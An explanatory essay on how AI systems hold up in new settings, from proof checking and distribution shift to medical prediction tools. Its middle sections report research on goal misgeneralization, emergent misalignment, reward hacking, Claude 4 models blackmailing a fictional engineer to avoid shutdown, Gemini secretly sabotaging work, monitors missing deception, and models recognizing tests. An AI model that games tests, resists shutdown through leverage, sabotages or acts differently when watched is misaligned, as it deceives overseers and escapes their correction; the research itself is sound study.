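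The first and third checks matter because a computer can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a, b and c can all be 0, which makes the statement false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

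Other statements take far more work to read. When the company Axiom announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, understanding the statement meant reading about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

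Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no Lean code to check their proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only papers that OpenAI had chosen to publish, so it does not give the error rate for everything the model wrote.

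When users can completely check each output, they have less need to know how often the model is right. If a program can verify each proof a model writes, users can discard the ones that fail. It then hardly matters whether the model is right 90% of the time or 1% of the time, except that the less accurate model needs more attempts. A hospital cannot do this with a program that predicts which patients will develop heart disease, because the hospital learns the answer only years later. It has to rely on evidence about how often the program was right for similar patients.

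Much AI work falls between these cases. Programmers can test code, but OWE-Bench showed that code can pass every provided check and still fail on other inputs. A passed test therefore supports a much weaker conclusion than a checked mathematical proof does.

### One success and a rate of success

Suppose a model writes a correct proof in 5% of its attempts at a certain problem, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

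1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A laboratory that makes 100 attempts and has a perfect checker will almost certainly get a correct proof, and it can truthfully announce that its model solved the problem. Someone who asks the same model once, with no checker, will get a wrong proof 95% of the time.

The checker must also be very accurate. Out of 100 attempts, about 5 are right and 95 are wrong. If the checker accepts every right proof and catches 95% of the wrong ones, it still accepts about 5 wrong proofs, so about half of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Repeated attempts also don't always help. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, all 100 attempts may fail in the same way.

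According to OpenAI, most of its results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so they were mostly not picked as the best of many separate runs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the computing used was equivalent, on average, to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An agent can try many ideas in that time, but it had to decide for itself which to keep.

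The 372 problems with publishable results were selected from about 4,000 that the model tried, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues count 63% of the 372 as claimed full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems tried. That rate is astonishing for major open problems, given that AI systems struggled with grade-school word problems as recently as 2021. The success rate on easier mathematics is presumably far higher.

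A user can't judge from either figure how much to trust an unchecked proof, because that depends on what the model did with the other 3,600 or so problems. Suppose all 372 published results are sound. If the model reported that it had failed on every other problem, almost everything it presents as a result is right. If it produced confident but wrong proofs for 1,000 of them, only about 27% of what it presents is right. Research on OWE-Bench gives some reason for caution, since all fourteen models overestimated how well their own work would do on hidden cases. But those were engineering tasks, such as aircraft design, and a model may judge its own proofs more accurately.

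### What broad training changed in experiments

CLIP's good results on unfamiliar pictures could have had several causes. It was trained on more varied pictures, and far more of them, than the standard network. It also learned from captions instead of fixed labels, through a different training procedure. In 2022, Fang and colleagues trained models to separate these causes and found that the variety of the training pictures explained most of the benefit, while captions and the training procedure contributed little or nothing.

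Later experiments examined what kind of variety mattered. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP without the pictures that most closely resembled the test pictures, and it still did well overall, so near-copies were not the main explanation. In 2024 the same group trained CLIP models on natural photographs only and found that they did much worse on drawings and other renditions. Much of CLIP's skill with drawings had come from seeing them in training, so drawings were mostly not a new kind of input for CLIP, although they were for the standard network.

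OpenAI's CLIP scored only 88% on handwritten digits, one of the easiest tests in machine learning, and a very simple method that worked directly from the pixels did better. When OpenAI searched CLIP's training data, it found almost no pictures like these digits. Few people would have expected this weakness in a model so good at recognizing objects in odd positions. CLIP is now old, and current models can read digits. But users of a broadly trained model still rarely know what its training data covered, so they cannot easily predict where the gaps are.

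Tabular foundation models are another example of broad training. They learn from a great many tables, real or artificial. A user can then supply rows with known answers, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid, and the model predicts the answers for new rows without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three tasks. One was to predict who would vote in the southern United States from examples of voters and non-voters elsewhere. Another was to predict high levels of lead in children's blood, with the children divided by household poverty into a familiar group and a new one. The third was to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan.

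The researchers measured the drop in AUC, the measure used in the eye-disease study. It ranged from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for lead. A drop of 0.060 means that a model wrongly ranks a negative case above a positive one in about 6 more of every 100 pairs. The kind of shift affected the drop more than how the developers had trained the model. Models that had learned from real tables scored highest on new groups because their scores were higher to begin with, but their average drop was 0.019, compared with 0.012 for models that had learned only from artificial tables.

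The breakdown by Loza and colleagues includes a few cases in which a model did slightly better on new groups, although they conclude that every model got worse. The loan results are also imprecise because the familiar test set had only 278 borrowers. At that size, an AUC near 0.72 has a margin of error of roughly 0.06, as large as the biggest drop in the study. The voting result is much more precise, and it is encouraging because most of the models performed almost as well in the South. But a user could not have predicted from the models' pretraining that the drop would be small for voting and larger for lead.

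A harsher test presents familiar problems in an unfamiliar form. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, in five obscure languages. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs are written as dialogue from a play. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change the numbers on it. All five languages can express any program that Python can. The researchers gave the models full documentation and counted a solution only if it passed all six test cases.

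The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the best result in the obscure languages was 9 of the 80 (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in any direction across a grid. No model solved any problem in Whitespace. GPT-5.4 achieved its result when it could run its program and correct it up to five times. Without that feedback, the models solved problems only from the easiest quarter of the set, and adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by 0.8 points.

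A model that can write an algorithm in Python may be unable to write it in another language, even when given the manual. It is less clear how much of this comes from unfamiliarity. Sharma and Chopra give two causes that reinforce each other: languages such as Brainfuck are rare in training data, and their inventors deliberately made them awkward to use. A human programmer who has mastered Python would also struggle with Brainfuck. Rarity alone doesn't explain the pattern of scores. The researchers counted 2,028 projects tagged with Brainfuck on the code-sharing site GitHub and only 86 tagged with Befunge-98, but the models did better in Befunge-98.

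In earlier work on obscure languages that resemble Python, worked examples raised accuracy in one language from 16.7% to 30.8%. Models seem to adapt more easily when a new language has something in common with one they already know. GPT-5.4 and the other models in the study are now at least a generation old, so current models may do much better. A developer could also deliberately train a model on Brainfuck, but this would show little about how the model would handle the next unfamiliar language.

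Rewording a problem without changing its meaning can change a language model's accuracy. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether general language models can replace networks designed for one kind of data. In one experiment, Fatemi and colleagues asked a language model the same question about the same network of connected points, but varied how they described the connections in words. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A specialized network can be designed to give the same result whatever order the points are listed in, which avoids one version of this problem. Rezaee found that language models competed with specialized networks in some areas, such as learning from very few examples, but found no evidence that they could replace specialized networks in general.

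### What would make testing unnecessary

The belief that a model no longer needs testing in each new setting can be stated as a precise prediction, such as that the model will meet an agreed standard of accuracy in at least 99% of the workplaces that might buy it. An independent group could check this by testing the model in 300 of those workplaces, chosen at random. If it met the standard in all 300, the rule of three would show, with 95% confidence, that it falls short in fewer than 1% of such workplaces. The next buyer could then reasonably skip its own test, if it could accept that risk.

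That buyer would be relying on 300 tests that other people had run. The result would also hold only for workplaces like those in the sample and for the model version the group tested, since retraining can change how a model behaves in new settings.

Other ways of establishing that a system is reliable on new inputs also require testing. Theory alone is not enough, because the bound on error in a new setting contains a term that nobody can estimate without labeled examples from that setting. A model could give a confidence score with each answer, and users could check only the answers with low scores. But they would first have to test whether the scores match the model's accuracy on their kind of input, using cases where they know the right answer.

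Mathematical proof is an exception. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. People can rely on that property for proofs the programs have never seen, without estimating an error rate from examples. Using these programs was a sensible precaution, because Lean itself had turned out to have a fault of the kind that can let a false proof through. Such a guarantee is possible because logicians can define a valid proof exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of a picture of a cow or a patient who will develop heart disease, so people have to judge a program that recognizes them by its results.

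Greater capability and broader training can still reduce how much testing a model needs. A model that has done well in many varied settings deserves more initial confidence in the next one, just as earlier engineering evidence can reduce the number of test miles a driverless car needs. That confidence may be enough for a task where mistakes are minor and easy to notice, such as suggesting titles for a talk. When mistakes are serious or hard to see, a buyer needs to know how similar the earlier settings were to its own, and a few hundred labeled cases from its own setting are usually better evidence of that than the model's record in mathematics.

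## Whether goals and safe conduct carry over to new situations

Most of the failures described so far are failures of skill, such as a network mislabeling a picture or an agent's program breaking on new data. A system can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. This can do more harm than a loss of skill because the system is still capable of achieving the wrong goal.

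### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

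In the training levels, an agent that followed the rule "get the coin" ended up in the same place and earned the same 10 points as one that followed "run to the right", so the reward never favored either rule. The agent learned whichever rule was easier to learn, which was apparently running right. The network that sorted stars and moons by position had the same problem, with labels instead of rewards.

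Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to mean that the agent acts capably, as if it were maximizing a different reward from the intended one, which does not require it to want anything. They also considered describing the behavior as heading for the wall, but further experiments favored "move right".

The score alone would not have shown the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, because an agent running right often bumps into the coin. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and the paper suggests the trained agent may have done better only because it avoided monsters and lava more successfully. Someone who saw only the 59.1% might have concluded that the agent was going for the coin and needed more practice.

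More varied training largely fixed this case. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The variety helped because the two rules now led to different rewards.

A designer still has to know which rules the training examples need to distinguish, and a little variety is not always enough. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Their training had not indicated whether color or shape mattered, but they chose the gem 89% of the time.

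### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers train language models in skills and in conduct, such as being honest and refusing to help with crimes. A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users intend, for example by deceiving them. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow task, and they want its conduct on other tasks to stay the same.

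A model's conduct does not always stay the same in new situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first reported the experiment in February 2025 and later published it in Nature. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning or comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding requests held back from training.

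The researchers also asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues compared the model with three others. One had trained on secure answers to the same kind of coding requests, and another had trained to comply with harmful requests. The third had trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of the three showed similar misalignment. The last comparison is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the request differed. The researchers therefore suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent the answers seem to imply.

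The 20% rate is a poor guide to how often a fine-tuned model will misbehave in use, and the original researchers say their questions may not predict practical harm. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked the eight questions because they brought out interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The rate also varied by model, as weaker models showed almost no effect while GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

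Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a different random seed. They then had the copies complete 240 neutral sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned with only one seed, so chance can affect how a model behaves outside its training task, as it can with underspecified image networks.

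Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character latent in the model, that the model learns the intent implied by the data, and that something in the training process favors broad changes. The paper also warns that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

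### Fixes, and what they left behind

One proposed fix is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that the models mostly learned the coding skill before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that became misaligned, stopping in time would have kept at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had studied a smaller model and doubted that early stopping would work. Early stopping may also leave some misalignment in the model, since one early-stopped model behaved about as badly as its fully trained version under hostile prompts. A developer can find the right moment to stop only by testing the model on matters unrelated to the task.

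Starting from a better-behaved model may not prevent emergent misalignment either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Tice and colleagues on models with four kinds of pretraining data. All four showed it after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been least misaligned beforehand.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three other fixes. Developers can mix the bad examples with good ones, train on good examples afterwards, or add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior acceptable in that context. The last method, called inoculation prompting, is based on the idea that a model that cheats with permission during training is less likely to become one that cheats in general.

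All three fixes looked successful on the standard questions. But when the researchers changed the form of the questions to resemble the training data, broad misalignment reappeared. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but 22.3% of the altered ones. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards worked much better, with a rate of 0.41% on the altered questions. The fixes did reduce the problem, some of them by a lot, but the standard test made the reduction look larger than it was. To write a better test, a developer would need to know what the bad examples looked like, and could often have used that knowledge to remove them.

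### Safe in chat, less safe with tools

Models can also become misaligned by learning to cheat. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a model sometimes finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward hack became misaligned more broadly. They then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account of the work, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models were tested as agents, so a company that tested only in chat would have missed it.

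Inoculation prompting worked better, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's experiments. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the problem and this fix in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned in simulated workplaces, which did not happen in runs on a version with the loopholes closed. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated but ended up about as well behaved as one that had never learned to. The fix may not work everywhere, since Jose and Stastny mention that another replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

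The researchers also tried to prepare the model by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards the model expressed this view when asked and kept to it in debates. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how further training would affect it.

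Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. In simulated offices, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. That training had been enough while people used the models mostly for chat.

The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. About 10,000 examples of good conduct in such scenarios lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios,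 and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. This is good evidence that safe conduct can carry over to new situations, because the training conversations involved no tools and no threat to the model itself.

Training on test-like scenarios also made the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's rate of 0% on these tests does not guarantee safe conduct in all situations.

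What a model learns from examples of good conduct also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they should have, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. As in CoinRun, the same examples were compatible with more than one lesson, but here the researchers used the earlier documents to choose which lesson each model learned.

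Models still behave differently in chat than when they can use tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) compared how five models handled unsafe requests in the two settings, using 2,304 prompts. Models sometimes refused in words but carried out the action anyway. In some cases, a model carried out up to 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. Refusal rates measured in chat therefore don't establish how safely a model will act as an agent, so agents need to be tested separately.

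### Classifiers that look for misconduct

Because safety training has gaps, developers often add a second model that reads conversations and flags the unsafe ones. These safety classifiers also learn from examples, so they may miss kinds of misconduct missing from those examples.

This is hard to measure on commercial classifiers because their training already covers most known kinds of failure. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own classifiers on a restricted set of examples and tested them on seven kinds of failure they had left out. They set each classifier to flag 1% of harmless conversations. At that setting, one typical classifier caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, but an average of only 31.3% across the unfamiliar kinds. Among the unfamiliar kinds,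 it caught 82.7% of conversations in which an assistant tried to control the user, but less than 3% of those in which the assistant deceived the user about its tools.

To see whether training on more kinds of failure would help, the researchers added some of the seven kinds to the training data and tested on the rest. Detection sometimes improved, but partly because some of the kinds resemble each other, so the researchers needed a way to separate the effect of variety from that of similarity.

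For each kind of failure, they trained one classifier on all six of the others together. They also trained six separate classifiers, each with only one of those kinds added, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. Both methods use the same material and benefit equally if one of the six kinds resembles the one being tested, so if the single classifier catches more, it must have learned something from the variety itself. It caught many more cases of scheming and of hidden tool use, but for most kinds of failure the two methods differed little. Six extra kinds is not much variety by commercial standards, so the experiment does not rule out that hundreds would help more. The results give developers a reason to test classifiers on kinds of failure held back from training.

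Feng and colleagues had more success when they added a detector that flags conversations unlike the training data, whether or not they seem unsafe. The best combination raised the average for the unfamiliar kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%. But many unfamiliar conversations are harmless, and one version flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 of these conversations to its training data reduced this to 7.6%.

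### When a model recognizes a test

All these tests of conduct rely on the model behaving in a test as it would in use. A language model may notice signs that a scenario is artificial, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently, the test does not measure how it would behave in use, even if the scenario looks realistic to the people who wrote it.

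Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, only 100 of 1,000 test cases can reveal misconduct, and the testers will see about five instances of it. They will report a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the real rate. Adding more cases of the same kind will make them more confident in this figure without correcting it.

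Models seem to pick up signs that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple programs to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. For each of the six models, the best program had an AUC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The internal activity therefore contains this information, but the result does not show that the models use it.

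Another measure is how often a model writes that it may be in a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran leading models of the time through a simulated research project, 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote this in 12 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5. Models from other companies did so in at most 2. These counts may be too low, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

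In the same scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro also secretly sabotaged the work more often than any other model. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it had mentioned a test and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, but the results do not fit the simple worry that models behave well whenever they suspect a test.

Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness changes behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes evidence of an effect. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, which changed the rate of covert misconduct. Abdelnabi and Salem altered test awareness directly and found that the effect differed between models in size and direction. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht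 and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test.

These results may be compatible. Changing a model's awareness and seeing its behavior change is stronger evidence of an effect than a correlation, but it shows the effect only in the models studied. Nayan and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model could have the first without the second. A tester would therefore have to check each model.

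At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the tests. Hua and colleagues tested a possible remedy. They trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

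## Medical AI in new hospitals and in trials

A program that predicts illness from X-rays or hospital records won't behave differently because it is being tested, and hospitals usually learn later which patients were ill. Researchers can therefore run a finished program on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data and count its mistakes. This is called external validation, which also includes tests on patients from a later period or a different population. Medical researchers have published hundreds of these tests, some on programs that hospitals were already using.

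Most of the studies report the AUROC, also called the AUC, which is the chance that a program scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until later. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018, the company released a program that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

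Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis program. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where the AUC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The program raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so it caught 33% of them, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Picking 18% of the stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the program was better than chance, but not by much. It flagged only 183 of the patients an alert could have helped most, those with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

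Both the hospital and the definition of sepsis had changed. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on two differences in the definition. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Antibiotics were among the program's inputs, so a score that rises after a doctor has ordered them may look like a good prediction but gives the doctor no new information.

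Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The Michigan result is strong evidence that the program gave poor early warning at that hospital, but weaker evidence that the move to a new hospital caused the drop, because the study also measured performance differently. Either way, a hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have overestimated the early warning it was getting.

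The program also did worse in some places than in others. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUC across several external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on the same 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Staff saw alerts from the new version, while the old one ran silently. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version,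 so this time the outside results roughly matched the developer's or beat them.

The sites still differed a good deal. To compare them, the researchers found the score cutoff at each site that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they tested.

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
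| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Michigan and Emory used the same program, but if Michigan had copied Emory's alert level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the program is better at detecting sepsis that patients have on arrival than sepsis that develops later in their stay, which is more common at specialist centers such as Michigan's.

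The last column of the table shows a limitation that the AUC does not reflect. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because they are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alert level that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

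Most alerts were also false. At MetroHealth, the program wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, but about 98% of patients had no sepsis, so four out of five flagged patients did not have it. Across the four sites, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the program saved lives.

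All four systems had fine-tuned the program before the test. The study therefore shows that a locally adjusted version works on later patients at the same hospitals, but not how well the program would work in a hospital that used it without fine-tuning. The alerts may also have inflated the results, because an alert may lead a doctor to order antibiotics and lab cultures, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis. This effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived.

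As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

### How often accuracy falls

The Epic program became well known partly because it did badly, so it can't show how often medical programs lose accuracy in a new hospital. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 studies that tested 86 programs for reading medical images, both on data from the original source and on outside data. Performance fell on the outside data for 70 of the programs (81%).

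*How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports little change for 40 of the programs, whose AUC changed by less than 0.05 in either direction. AUC fell by between 0.05 and 0.10 for another 21 and by at least 0.10 for 21 more. It rose by 0.05 or more for four programs. A drop of 0.10 is serious because a program whose AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 ranks twice as many pairs of patients wrongly.

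Seventy scores dropped and 16 held steady or rose. That split is much too lopsided to be chance, which would push about as many scores up as down if changing hospitals made no difference. Part of the pattern may come from the original scores being too high, because developers who choose the version that does best on their own data are partly choosing a lucky result.

The review covers only programs with a published external test, and Yu and colleagues warn that publication bias may have affected which results appeared. The outside datasets were usually smaller than the original ones, and only three studies collected any data prospectively, from new patients as they arrived. The reviewers looked for study features associated with larger drops in performance but found none, so a hospital could not have told from a study's published description whether the program was likely to be among the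 half that changed little or the quarter that got much worse.

The review *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* pooled results for programs that look for these two cancers. The AUC was 0.93 in internal tests, which use held-back data from the original source, and 0.90 in external tests. The programs caught 89% of cancers in internal tests and 83% in external ones, but were slightly better at correctly identifying healthy patients in the external tests. The internal and external results come from partly different sets of studies, so some of the difference may be due to the programs rather than the hospitals.

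Programs that predict low body temperature during surgery had a larger drop in performance in external validation. Patients who get too cold on the operating table are more likely to bleed or develop infections, and staff can warm those at risk. In *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation*, the physician Yesil (2026) summarizes a review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research that covered 28 studies and 60,796 patients. The average C-index, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the AUC, was 0.84 on the training data and in internal validation, and 0.76 in external validation.

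Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting, but programs that had mainly memorized their training patients should also have done worse on held-back patients from the same hospitals, and on average they did not. The figures fit better with a difference between hospitals, such as colder operating rooms or different kinds of surgery, although those internal checks may have been too lenient to detect overfitting.

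The review also found that many of the programs used information from the operation itself, such as its total length, to predict something that happens during it. An anesthetist who wants a warning before the first cut does not have that information. Neither kind of validation would necessarily reveal this fault, because researchers have the operation's length in their records at both the original hospital and a new one.

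### How X-rays revealed the hospital

A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show what went wrong, but in one case researchers found a cause and reproduced it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept X-rays from an Indiana hospital network for external testing. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labeled as pneumonia when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

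A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both places combined. But its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone.

The combined score can be higher than either hospital's score because the AUC compares pairs of patients. In the combined test, nearly three-quarters of the pairs matched a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A program can rank those pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital. The researchers calculated that ignoring the X-rays and scoring every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would give an AUC of 0.861.

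The researchers trained a network to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two places. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering up the token would not have hidden the source, because on average nearly three-quarters of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

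The network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815. All the patients there came from a single hospital system, so identifying that system did not help the network distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 in the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899, but the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The imbalance therefore seems to have made the network worse on patients from a new hospital while improving its internal result. The researchers could increase or reduce this shortcut learning on real medical images by changing the training data.

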